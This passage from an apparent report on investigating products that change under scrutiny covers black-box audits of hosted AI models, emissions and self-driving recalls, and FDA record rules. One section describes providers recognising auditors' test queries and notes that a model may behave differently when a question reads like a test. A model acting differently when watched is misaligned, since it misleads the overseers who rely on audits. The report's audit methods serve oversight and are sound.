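Suppose "Yes" and "Ask" are equally likely, and an update then makes "Yes" 1% more likely than "Ask". At temperature 1, the chance of "Yes" rises only from 50% to 50.25%, and an auditor would need hundreds of thousands of answers to notice. But a temperature of 0.001 raises the ratio between the two words to the power 1,000, or about 21,000 to 1, so the model outputs "Yes" almost every time. On an ordinary input, where "Ask" already had a 92% chance, the model would output "Ask" before and after the update, and the test would not detect the update.

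To find border inputs, the researchers send many very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keep those whose replies differ. They record 50 replies to each of five such inputs and later collect three more for each. If an input is still evenly balanced, it has a one in four chance of giving the same word three times. All five would do so only about once in 1,000 tests, so five unanimous results are a strong sign of a change.

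The researchers tested these methods on open models they had deliberately altered. In the table, accuracy is the chance that a test gives an altered model a higher suspicion score than an unaltered one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Method | Access needed | Cost of hourly checks for a year | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Text of the answers | $146 | 67% accuracy |
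| Rank-based testing | Text of the answers and a trusted copy of the model | No published figure | Better than model equality testing for the same number of calls |
| Token probabilities | Probabilities reported with each answer | $0.14 | 92% accuracy, and can detect a single step of training |
| B3IT | First word of each answer, at temperature 0 | $2.20 | 90% accuracy, or 87% for a single step of training |

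The figures are only roughly comparable. The first and third rows come from the 2025 paper by Chauvin and colleagues, which gives the cost of sending one request per prompt each hour, although a full test needs several. The 2026 paper gives the cost of running a complete B3IT test every hour and uses a different set of altered models. In that paper, model equality testing did better at temperature 0, reaching 88% for $67 a year.

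Both papers also report monitoring commercial services. In 2025, the researchers tracked token probabilities on 189 of these services for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of which affected models with public weights. They flagged none on the 19 services from OpenAI. They set a high threshold to avoid false alarms, so they may have missed smaller changes. When they asked four providers about suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details.

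In the 2026 study, B3IT flagged changes on 8 of 53 services in 23 days. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one, a redirect from one Mistral model to an entirely different one. The researchers had selected cheap services, so the results are weaker evidence about the most expensive models. B3IT in its present form cannot test some of those, such as Claude Fable 5.1, which does not accept a temperature setting.

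None of these methods reveals what changed or why. An alarm could mean new weights, an edited prompt, different chips or a faulty server. The methods can also miss the change that matters most. If an outsider had monitored the pharmacy's chatbot by sending it "x", the new model on day 40 would probably have set off an alarm, but the day 5 filter would not have, because it acts only on questions about medicines. The outsider would also have had trouble running the two cheapest tests, since a chatbot on a shop's website does not normally report probabilities or let customers choose the temperature.

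An alarm is still useful to an investigator because it has a date. A regulator that knows something changed on day 40 can demand the company's records for that day and challenge a version log that shows no change.

### When the provider recognises the test

A provider that knows which requests come from an auditor can treat them differently, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars ran more cleanly when their software detected an emissions test. A request for "x" every hour is easy to spot. The provider could send it to the old model or return a stored reply while everyone else gets the new version. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their 2025 paper, but note that doing this could create inconsistencies elsewhere and would badly damage a provider's reputation if discovered.

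Providers can also obstruct a test without singling out the tester. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models when customers used them through OpenRouter. This made one-token checks impossible there, though OpenAI's own service still allowed them. The researchers did not learn the reason, and the change may have had nothing to do with monitoring.

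The news publishers make the more serious allegation that OpenAI created filters and blocks to discourage them from collecting evidence of copying, according to MLex's *News outlets file unsealed allegations that OpenAI discouraged evidence collection* (2025). If such a filter also applied to ordinary users, later tests would be less informative about the product's earlier behavior but would still accurately describe the product at the time of testing. If it applied only to people whom OpenAI suspected of gathering evidence, their tests would also be misleading about what ordinary users were getting at the time.

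Auditors can make their requests harder to recognise as tests. Zhu and colleagues' test uses questions like those of real users and sends each one only once, so that there is no repeated pattern to detect. An auditor can also spread the questions over many accounts, networks and times of day. Disguise does not help against a provider that secretly sends a random 5% of all requests to a cheaper model. Only about five in 100 answers would come from that model, and the auditor would need to ask many more questions to notice. Disguise is also only a partial solution if the model itself behaves differently when a question reads like a test, which can happen without anyone at the company arranging it.

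A regulator with legal powers can check afterwards whether it received special treatment by comparing its own results with the company's logs. Suppose it sent the pharmacy's chatbot 600 questions about pairs of medicines from its own office during the first five days and received no dangerous answers. It then finds in the logs that customers received 18 dangerous answers in their 600 conversations, a rate of 3%. If the regulator's questions had carried the same risk, the chance of receiving no dangerous answers would have been less than one in 80 million.

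The regulator would first have to rule out an innocent explanation, such as having phrased its questions more carefully than customers do. It could run the customers' exact questions twice on a snapshot that includes the chain's routing rules, labelled once as coming from the regulator's office and once as coming from a customer. If only the run labelled as a customer's produced dangerous answers, the chatbot was answering the regulator differently.

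## Software that changed under investigation: Microsoft, Volkswagen, Tesla and Waymo

Long before chatbots were common, American investigators dealt with products that changed during a case. Microsoft altered an online service that was part of the dispute over Windows. Volkswagen offered a repair while regulators were still asking what was wrong with its diesel cars. Tesla and Waymo sent new software to their cars over the air. Unlike the pharmacy's regulator, these investigators could usually find an old copy of the product or at least watch it work on public roads.

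### Microsoft: removing the browser from Windows

The US government and a group of states sued Microsoft in May 1998 for abusing its monopoly in operating systems. Among other things, the Justice Department alleged that Microsoft had tied its browser, Internet Explorer, to Windows in order to hinder Netscape, which made a rival browser. Microsoft replied that the browser was an integral part of Windows 98.

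Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton University, tested that claim for the government. He and a few assistants wrote a 600-line program to remove web browsing from Windows 98. Felten testified that computers still started, stayed stable and ran other companies' software afterwards, the journalist Fellows reported. Microsoft objected that the program merely hid the browser. Felten had also studied several versions of Windows and found that the browser became harder to remove with each one, according to The Register's *DoJ expert shows how to split IE and Windows 98* (1998). That trend fit the government's argument that Microsoft had combined the two products for commercial rather than technical reasons.

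The argument then turned to Windows Update, the online service that supplied Windows 98 users with new software. The government said that Microsoft changed the service after receiving Felten's program, and that the service then failed on computers where the program had run. Fellows notes that Jim Allchin, a senior Microsoft executive, had seen the program before he testified on 29 September 1998 and had not mentioned any problems with it. The timing fits the government's account but cannot show whether Microsoft meant to break the program or changed the service for some ordinary reason.

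Both sides tried to settle the technical question with demonstrations. The reporter Collins described how Microsoft's lawyer had Felten run the program on a new laptop at the witness stand. A new computer was a good starting point because it had little or no software left from earlier experiments.

Microsoft's own demonstration was much weaker. On 1 February 1999 the company played a video of what Felten's program supposedly did to Windows 98. Allchin said he had supervised and directed it, according to The Register's *That video* (1999). The next day the government's lawyer, David Boies, paused the tape at a window whose title was wrong for a computer that had run Felten's program. Allchin conceded that the video seemed to show the wrong computer, but Microsoft later said it was the right one and that other software had changed the title. The judge said the discrepancy cast doubt on the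 video's reliability, and Microsoft filmed a new demonstration with government observers in the room.

The video might have shown a real fault, but it could not prove the cause because nobody could tell from it which software was on the computer in each scene. An AI company that films its old chatbot behaving well would face the same objection unless it could identify the version, for example by its hashes.

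The trial judge ruled in April 2000 that Microsoft had illegally tied Internet Explorer to Windows 98, a finding the Justice Department later relied on when it proposed remedies. An appeals court set aside the tying ruling in 2001 but upheld the finding that Microsoft had unlawfully protected its monopoly, partly by mixing browser and operating system code.

Felten could compare versions of Windows because Microsoft had sold them to the public, and a disc from 1998 still held that year's software. Windows Update, however, ran on Microsoft's servers. Once Microsoft changed it, nobody outside the company could restore the earlier service, even with a perfect copy of Windows.

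### Volkswagen: a recall that did not cure the cars

On 18 September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of fitting its diesel cars with software to cheat emissions tests. The charge covered four-cylinder Volkswagens and Audis of model years 2009 to 2015, according to the California Air Resources Board's statement *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The software recognised an official test and turned on the full emissions controls only during the test, as Kotrba (2015) explains in *US EPA busts VW on diesel emissions cheat device; VW responds*. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which help to form smog.

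A car can recognise a test without any signal from the laboratory. During the test, its wheels turn on rollers while the steering wheel stays still, and its speed follows a published pattern. According to the EPA's notice, the software's inputs included steering position, speed, running time and air pressure.

By the time of the notice, Volkswagen had already changed many of the cars. After road tests published in 2014 raised questions, the company blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions. In December 2014 it offered a voluntary recall of almost 500,000 cars in the United States, saying new software would fix the problem.

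Another update made the cheating more effective. In the statement of facts attached to its 2017 guilty plea, Volkswagen admitted that it had given some older cars software that used the steering angle to recognise tests more precisely. Employees had told regulators and customers that the update was an improvement. An investigator who accepted that description would have mistaken the update for a repair.

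Researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, had first put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and driven them on American roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, although both had passed the standard tests in California's laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so faulty equipment was unlikely to explain the Volkswagens' high readings. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* credits the researchers' work with prompting the official inquiry.

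CARB began testing recalled cars in May 2015. Its letter to Volkswagen of 18 September describes three kinds of test on a 2012 model with the new software:

| Test | Result after the recall |
|---|---|
| Official laboratory cycles | The car failed the nitrogen oxide limit on some of them |
| Portable equipment on the road | Emissions fell somewhat but were still far too high |
| One part of an official cycle, repeated many times in the laboratory | Emissions kept rising, although the exhaust system was warm enough to clean them |

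In the third test, engineers could control conditions more closely than on the road, but they did not put the car through the normal test sequence. A healthy exhaust system should have kept emissions low once it had warmed up, so traffic or weather could not easily explain the rise in emissions.

CARB gave Volkswagen its results on 8 July. None of the company's explanations fitted the results, and the regulators would not approve the 2016 diesel models without an explanation that did. On 3 September Volkswagen admitted that it had built the cars to defeat the tests. Measurements had already proved that emissions were high and that the recall had not fixed them, but Volkswagen explained why only when its sales for the next year were at risk.

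After that, the regulators examined each proposed repair before accepting it. CARB rejected Volkswagen's recall plan for the 2-litre cars on 12 January 2016, and the EPA agreed that the plan could not be approved, according to EPA's *California Air Resources Board rejects VW 2-liter diesel recall plan*. The agencies also had to judge repairs separately for different groups of cars. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, both agencies approved a modification in July 2017 for one group of 2009 to 2014 cars, including diesel Jettas and Golfs, but six weeks later they refused one for Passats with manual gearboxes.

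The EPA also told every car maker that it was adding checks for such software to its usual tests, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*. Companies have a harder time cheating on a test they cannot fully predict, which is also why auditors try to disguise their questions to AI providers.

### Tesla: two million cars updated over the air

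Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed and its distance from the car ahead, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, suspected that the system let drivers stop paying attention and investigated it for more than two years.

On 12 December 2023 Tesla filed a recall that covered every model it had built with any version of Autopilot. Tesla conceded in its report that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse", as quoted by NHTSA. It did not agree with the agency's findings but promised more warnings and alerts, according to Electrek (2024). The remedy was a software update that the cars downloaded, so most owners did not need to visit a garage.

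ABC 17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla’s recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot* reported that part of the update worked only if the owner switched it on, and that a driver could easily switch it off. Two cars with the same update could therefore behave differently, so an investigator would need a car's settings as well as its software version to judge what the driver experienced before a crash.

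NHTSA used crash records and its own tests to establish what Autopilot had done before the recall. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the paper that closed the investigation, describes a review of 956 crashes. The agency set aside about half, for example because the data were too thin or another driver was to blame. It sorted the remaining 467:

| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
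| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle in its path | 211 |
| The car left the road where grip was poor, such as in the wet | 145 |
| The car left the road after the driver switched off the steering by accident | 111 |

These records were incomplete because Tesla learned of crashes mainly through the cars' data links, and mostly of those severe enough to set off an airbag. The agency noted that airbags deploy in only about 18% of the crashes that police record. The 467 crashes were strong evidence of a pattern in serious accidents, but nobody could calculate Autopilot's overall crash rate from them.

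In April 2024 NHTSA opened a recall query, which examines whether a recall fixed the problem. The agency knew of at least 20 crashes involving cars that had received the update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). That count alone cannot show whether the risk went up or down, because it doesn't account for how many miles updated cars had driven on Autopilot.

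NHTSA got better evidence from a direct comparison. Its testers covered the driver-facing camera in cars with and without the update and found no difference in when the warnings began. They tested only one part of the remedy under one condition, and Tesla could fairly say that other parts had changed. But Tesla had promised to improve the part they tested, and the result did not depend on crashes.

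Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars, or almost 99%, by the end of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure measures only how many cars received the remedy. NHTSA does not appear to have published a decision on the query by early December 2026, more than two and a half years after opening it.

Some of the remaining 23,728 cars presumably still run the old software, two years after Tesla replaced it, so an investigator could buy or borrow one.

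### Waymo: the school buses

American drivers must generally stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo taxi in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around it near children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after seeing a media report. The agency wrote in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that similar incidents had very likely already happened, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

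The agency had to rely on the news because nobody had crashed, and a dangerous act that hurts nobody may not trigger a mandatory crash report. Such a report did prompt the investigation when a Waymo hit a child near a California school in January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026).

#### The fault and the fix

Waymo gave its account of the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had long had a feature that made them move out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. A car waiting for a school bus could then determine that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the way. Neither the feature nor the change was obviously dangerous alone, and a test of the feature before the release would have found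 nothing wrong.

Waymo decided on a fix on 30 October and installed it on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, before it had decided on a recall. On 24 November Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, emailed the company to ask whether it had developed a fix and, if so, whether it planned to file a recall. On 2 December Waymo decided to file one, and it submitted the report on 10 December.

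By then, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 violations. Five had happened in November after Waymo said it had updated its software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Those facts alone don't show whether the fix had failed, because Waymo spread the update over 13 days. A car that passed a bus on 10 November might still have been running the old release.

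NHTSA asked the right question to find out. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, the agency demanded the software version on each car at the time of each incident, precise enough to capture every update. It also demanded:

- a list of every relevant change since March 2020, with its date, its reason, and the versions before and after it
- whether Waymo had withdrawn the unmodified version, and when
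- any relevant change that might reach the cars in the next 120 days
- video from at least 30 seconds before each violation until 30 seconds after it
- the number of times each car had met a stopped school bus

If Waymo failed to answer, it risked penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, to a maximum of about $139 million. The pharmacy's regulator could copy most of this letter and ask for the version that produced each answer, the changes to the prompt and filters, the planned replacement of the model on day 40, and the number of customers who had asked about two medicines.

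#### Violations after the fix

Later incidents more clearly happened after Waymo's update. CBT News reported another violation in Austin on 1 December, two weeks after Waymo finished it. The district's count had reached 24 by mid-January, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026).

An incident on 12 January 2026 shows why the date is still not enough. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends improvements but cannot punish anyone. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. It then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended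 stop arms.

This failure differed from the one in the recall report. The car had stopped and had not decided to get out of the way. Its software apparently could not interpret the signals with confidence, and a remote assistant gave it the wrong answer. The November fix could have worked as Waymo intended without preventing the violation. An investigator who reran only the driving software would miss the cause, because the remote assistants were also part of the service.

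The bus had cameras that film passing vehicles, so the board did not have to rely on Waymo to learn what the car had done. The evidence also showed that five other vehicles passed the same bus. Waymo argues that it has a better record around school buses than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). One stop is too little evidence to settle that claim, and a violation would still be unlawful even if Waymo's rate of violations were low.

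Talk1370 reported that the board added an incident of 25 March to its investigation. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA replaced its original investigation with a recall query covering 2,895 cars. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that, according to NHTSA, most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the fix. The query will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

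Waymo's school bus incidents may have become less frequent after the software fix, even though most of those NHTSA counted came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, while almost a year passed between the fix and the query. In an invented example, if there were 20 incidents in those nine weeks and 30 in the next 36 school weeks, 60% would have come after the fix, although the weekly number had fallen from 2.2 to 0.8. The real figures are not public, and Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA's filing marks the total as confidential. The agency could calculate the two rates properly using the number of school buses that the cars met before and after the fix.

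Waymo says it has received no citations since March. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because schools were closed for part of that time and a violation leads to a citation only if a person sees it or a camera records it. The company has also had trouble with other repairs. According to NHTSA, Waymo recalled its software in June over freeway construction zones, after restricting freeway driving while it looked for the causes. In November it issued another recall over closed freeway lanes, days after California barred its cars from freeways (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*).

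### How far the comparison with a chatbot holds

Old copies survived in different places in the four cases:

| Product | Where the old version survived | What outsiders could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Windows 98 | Discs and computers that customers owned | The whole program, but not the earlier Windows Update |
| Volkswagen diesels | Cars that had not yet had the recall | Exhaust on any road |
| Tesla Autopilot | Cars that had not installed the update | Warnings, steering and some crashes |
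| Waymo taxis | Waymo's own files, if it kept them | Driving on public streets |
| A hosted chatbot | The company's own files, if it kept them | Their own conversations |

Of the four companies, Waymo is by far the most like a chatbot company. It owns every affected car and replaced the software on all of them in 13 days, without asking an owner or a dealer. If it also deleted its files, nobody could run the September release again. Investigators could still reconstruct much of what happened, because a taxi passes a school bus in view of witnesses and cameras. The pharmacy's chatbot gave its dangerous answer to one customer on her own screen. For a chatbot, stored conversations have to provide the evidence that bus cameras provided in Austin, and the company under investigation controls those conversations.

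AI models that anyone can download, such as Stable Diffusion, are more like Windows 98 because investigators can save a copy. But the copy lacks any prompts, filters or live data that a company added, just as the Windows disc did not contain Windows Update.

Retesting after a repair also works for a chatbot if someone tested it before the repair. CARB could compare the recalled Volkswagens with earlier results, and NHTSA had Teslas with and without the update. The pharmacy's regulator will have no old chatbot to test on day 60. If it hears of the problem on day 3, it should ask the public chatbot many questions and save the answers before it contacts the company. Suppose 90 of 3,000 answers are dangerous on day 3, and only two are when the regulator asks the same questions on day 60. It should then ask 3,000 questions that the chain has never seen. If 60 of those answers are dangerous, the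 repair mostly covers the original questions, much as Volkswagen's controls worked best in the official test.

A snapshot of a chatbot, where one exists, is in some ways better evidence than a used car. The car has worn parts, each road test takes time, and the weather varies between tests.

The recall system also gave investigators a public document that chatbot companies seldom have to produce. In its report, Waymo named the faulty release, explained the fault and dated the fix. However, the duty to file depends on a finding that the defect affects safety, not on the update itself. Waymo had repaired every car 15 days before it decided on a recall. A duty to report any update that corrects dangerous behaviour would leave less to the company's judgement. The report can also be useful before the final remedy is ready. When Waymo recalled cars that might drive into floodwater, it had only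 an interim remedy, and NHTSA told it to describe the final one in an amended report.

Car regulators can also pressure a company by withholding approval, which most authorities dealing with chatbots cannot do. The EPA and CARB could refuse to approve Volkswagen's next models, and California could keep Waymo off its freeways. An ordinary chatbot usually needs no approval before release, so a company that explains an old version poorly can keep releasing new ones while the investigator waits.

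## How drug and medical device regulators deal with change

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can withhold approval from a product, as the EPA and California did with Volkswagen's cars. It also makes drug companies preserve evidence before anyone has complained. Patients may have swallowed most of a bad batch of tablets before an inspector hears of it, so the company must keep a history of every batch and some tablets from it.

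### Batch records, reserve samples and audit trails

A **batch record** shows which ingredients and equipment went into a batch, who carried out and checked each step, and the batch's laboratory results. *§ 211.180 General requirements*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), requires the company to keep its production, control and distribution records for at least one year after the batch expires. Inspectors can read and copy them. At least once a year, the company must also use its records to review each drug's quality and any complaints, recalls and investigations.

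**Reserve samples** let someone check the record against the product. Section 211.170 requires a company to keep a sample of each batch of a finished drug, normally until a year after the expiry date (Global Key Solutions, *What about reserve samples for pharmaceutical product and materials?*, 2025). The company must also keep a sample from each lot of active ingredient in each shipment. According to the text published by the government's printing office (GPO, 2013), this sample must be at least twice the quantity needed for all the specification tests except two for contamination, so someone can run those tests and repeat them later.

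Separate rules require laboratories that run studies comparing a generic drug with the original to keep samples of what they tested, so that the FDA can check them. Missing samples are among the most common problems that inspectors find at these sites, according to FDA's *Retention Samples*.

The third safeguard is the **audit trail**, which the rules known as Part 11 require for electronic records. Suppose a chemist measures a tablet at 88% of its labelled strength, below the permitted 90%, and later changes the figure to 96%. Under eCFR's *§ 11.10 Controls for closed systems*, the computer must automatically record the date and time of the change, and the 88% must stay readable. The company must limit access to authorised people and keep the trail for at least as long as the record. Part 11 does not require hash chains or a deposit outside the company, so an administrator with enough access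 might still alter the trail without leaving a trace.

### One suspect tablet and one suspect answer

In a hypothetical case, a patient complains in March 2028 that her blood pressure tablets have stopped working. Her packet is from batch 17, which expires in June 2028, so the company must still have the records and the sample. According to the batch record, the tablets had 99% of their labelled strength when they left the factory. A laboratory tests her remaining tablets and finds 81%.

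The laboratory then tests the reserve sample. If those tablets are at 98%, the batch was probably sound and her tablets weakened later, perhaps in a hot car. If they are at 82%, the whole batch has probably weakened, and the company can use its distribution records to trace the rest.

An investigator could follow the same steps for the answer that the pharmacy's chatbot gave on day 1:

| Step | Suspect tablet | Suspect answer |
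|---|---|---|
| Identify what the customer received | Batch number on the packet | Version log, because a screenshot seldom shows the version |
| Find out how the company made it | Batch record | Version log, with the prompt and filters |
| Get something to test | Other tablets from the batch | A snapshot, if anyone saved one |
| Test it | A few dozen tablets, which the tests destroy | Thousands of re-runs, which use nothing up |
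| Allow for outside conditions | Heat and damp since the sale | The drug database and prescription service as they were at that minute |

The snapshot is in one respect better evidence than the tablets, because a copy of the model's weights is identical to the original, while a reserve tablet only resembles the one the patient took. Engineers can also look for much rarer faults. If one tablet in 10,000 were defective and the company had kept 60, there would be a 99.4% chance that none of the 60 was defective. If the model had an equally rare fault, engineers could ask the snapshot the customer's question 30,000 times and have a 95% chance of seeing it.

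A tablet contains all its ingredients, but the chatbot retrieved some of its inputs from elsewhere. On day 1 its lookup of the customer's prescriptions timed out, and a copy of the weights would not show that. The chatbot's answers also vary by chance more than tablets from a well-mixed batch, which are nearly the same. Even after many re-runs, the investigator still needs the output log or the screenshot to prove what this customer read.

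A chatbot also has no expiry date to count from, so a regulator copying the drug rules would need another starting point, such as the day the company withdrew the version.

### Ranbaxy: false dates on stability tests

On 13 May 2013 the American subsidiary of Ranbaxy, an Indian generic drug maker, pleaded guilty to seven felonies. It admitted distributing adulterated drugs from two Indian factories, failing to file required reports and lying to the FDA, according to Skadden's *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement* (2013). In American law, "adulterated" covers drugs made without proper controls, even if nobody can prove that a particular tablet was bad. A similar rule for chatbots would make it an offence to run one without a version log, whatever answers it gave.

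An insider and FDA inspectors both helped uncover the fraud. Dinesh Thakur, a former Ranbaxy executive, had filed a whistleblower lawsuit that stayed sealed until the day Ranbaxy pleaded guilty (Eban, 2013, *Maker of generic Lipitor pleads guilty to selling 'adulterated drugs'*). Inspectors had cited the factory at Paonta Sahib for poor record keeping and inadequate stability testing. The bad batches included an epilepsy drug and an antibiotic, according to IndustryWeek's *US Fines Indian Drug Giant Ranbaxy $500 Million*.

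Stability tests show whether a drug keeps its strength until it expires. A manufacturer stores tablets under fixed conditions and tests some of them at set intervals, such as three, six and nine months. Ranbaxy admitted making false statements to the FDA in 2006 and 2007 about these tests. The Justice Department said the company had run some tests weeks or months after the dates it reported, and had run others on the same day or a few days apart when they should have been months apart.

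A false test date can hide a drug's loss of strength. Suppose a tablet falls to 97% of its original strength after three months, 94% after six and 91% after nine. At that rate it will soon drop below 90%. If the laboratory instead runs all three tests in the ninth month and backdates two of them, the file will show 91% each time, and the drug will look stable.

A reserve sample would not expose the backdating, because it shows only how strong the tablets are now. An automatic time stamp from the laboratory's equipment could expose it if nobody had tampered with the clock. An AI company could commit the same fraud by running its safety tests after a complaint and dating them before the release. An investigator would then need a time stamp that the company did not control, or a witness like Thakur.

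Ranbaxy agreed to pay $500 million, of which $150 million was for criminal fines and forfeiture and $350 million was to settle civil claims (HHS OIG, *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million*, 2013). Thakur received about $48.6 million. Ranbaxy's Indian parent pointed out that the conduct was several years old and that its current managers had cooperated.

Ranbaxy remained under FDA supervision after the payment. In 2012 it had accepted a consent decree, a court order that both sides agree to and a judge can enforce, and Citeline's *Ranbaxy's $500 Million Settlement Includes Criminal Penalties* reported that the decree still applied to the company's operations. A company that breaks such a decree is disobeying a court, so the FDA does not have to start a new case.

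### From inspection to close-out letter

Before going to court, the FDA usually gives a company a chance to correct a problem. At the end of an inspection, the inspectors list their objections on a document called Form 483. The list is not a final decision, and companies often reply by describing what they have fixed or intend to fix.

Some companies used to send reply after reply to inspection findings for months, and the FDA delayed its warning letters while staff read them. Under a programme that began in September 2009, the agency generally gives companies 15 business days to reply. It reviews a reply that arrives in time before deciding whether to send a warning letter, but will not ordinarily delay the letter for a later one, according to FDA's *Review of Post-Inspection Responses* (2009). A company can keep improving its product after the deadline, but reporting those changes will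 not ordinarily delay the letter.

An FDA warning letter describes significant violations that could lead to a seizure, an injunction or a prosecution. According to the FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual* (2024), the agency generally does not send one if the company has already corrected everything adequately. A promise or a partial fix usually isn't enough to prevent the letter. Under the manual, officials should consider the company's history, whether it knew of the problem, how dangerous the product is, whether the fix covers related products, and whether the company has supplied documents proving the fix. The FDA can also act without sending a warning letter first, for instance if a violation is intentional or could injure someone.

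Companies usually get another 15 business days to answer the letter, though this is more a custom than a strict rule. FDA Law Blog's *You've Got Mail and Twice the Time to Respond* (2025) looked at about 200 letters the FDA's device centre sent over five years and found only two exceptions, both of which allowed 30 days.

The FDA can end the case with a close-out letter, but only after the company has corrected the violations and the agency has verified the corrections, usually by inspecting again. It will not close out a violation that nobody can correct (FDA's *About Warning and Close-Out Letters*). In a January 2025 close-out letter, the FDA told a company that it "appears" to have addressed the violations, and that later inspections would test whether the corrections lasted (FDA's *Safecor Health LLC* (2025)).

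The rules for products sold online are the most useful for AI. Under the FDA manual, the agency may refuse to close a case when the only fix is a correction to a website, because the company can easily reverse it. Officials should send the warning soon after they last saw the illegal claim, and include that date. The pharmacy's day 5 filter is just as easy to reverse. A regulator using this approach would record the dangerous answer and its date, accept the filter as a first step, and close the case only after the chatbot had passed tests through several later updates.

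However, verification covers the current product. A follow-up inspection can confirm that a factory now works properly, but it can't establish how many bad tablets the factory sold before. The FDA still needs the old records and samples for that.

### Changes that the FDA authorises in advance

Many medical devices need the FDA's authorisation before sale, and significant changes to them can require another application. For software that learns from new data, its maker might have to apply again and again. Congress therefore allowed the agency to authorise a **predetermined change control plan**, which sets out future changes in advance. The current guidance for AI devices dates from August 2025 and replaced a version of December 2024. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) asks for three things:

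- a description of each planned change
- the methods for developing, testing and releasing it, including the results it must achieve
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together

The plan is optional and should contain only changes that would otherwise need a new application. *Final Guidance* (2025), an FDA webinar on the earlier version, explains how a maker uses the plan. The maker first checks that the plan lists the change, then that it has followed the plan's methods and met its targets. If so, the maker can release the change without asking the FDA, but must document the change and its analysis in its quality system. Otherwise, the maker must decide under the ordinary rules whether to apply again.

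Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot were a medical device, and the chain had a plan that allowed it to reword the system prompt. With each new prompt, the chatbot would have to answer 3,000 test questions about pairs of medicines without giving one dangerous answer.

| Change | Result under the plan |
|---|---|
| A new prompt passes all 3,000 questions | The chain can release it, and must document the change and the test |
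| A new prompt gives 90 dangerous answers | The plan does not cover it |
| The developer replaces the model on day 40 | The plan does not cover it, because it lists only prompts |
| The chatbot starts to recommend doses | The plan does not cover it, and the new use probably needs its own application |

Prompt 12, which made dangerous answers much more common, would have failed before any customer saw it. But the chain could not have solved the day 40 problem by writing "any newer model" into the plan. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes that a plan does not permit unrestricted model replacement. The EU's AI Act makes a similar exception for changes defined in advance, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be.

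#### An update to a lung diagnosis program

Fibresolve reads chest scans to help doctors recognise a disease that scars the lungs. Its maker, IMVARIA, added a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. It made the change under a plan the FDA had authorised with the original product. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

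| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it identified | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
| Patients without the disease whom it cleared | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |

The difference is small enough to be due to chance. The plan required version 2 to meet the same overall accuracy targets as the original product and to be less than ten percentage points worse than version 1. Version 2 easily passed the comparison with version 1. Some of the researchers work for IMVARIA, so the company was testing its own product, but the plan had set the ten-point margin beforehand.

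The two versions disagreed about ten patients. The published totals imply that version 2 was right about eight of them and version 1 about the other two. An investigator who tested the wrong version on one of those ten cases would reach the wrong conclusion about the diagnosis, even though the two versions are almost equally accurate overall. IMVARIA could make the comparison only because it still had a working copy of version 1, which it also kept in service for patients without a lung capacity measurement. A company that must compare each update with the authorised version has a good reason to keep that version running.

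#### Few makers use the plans

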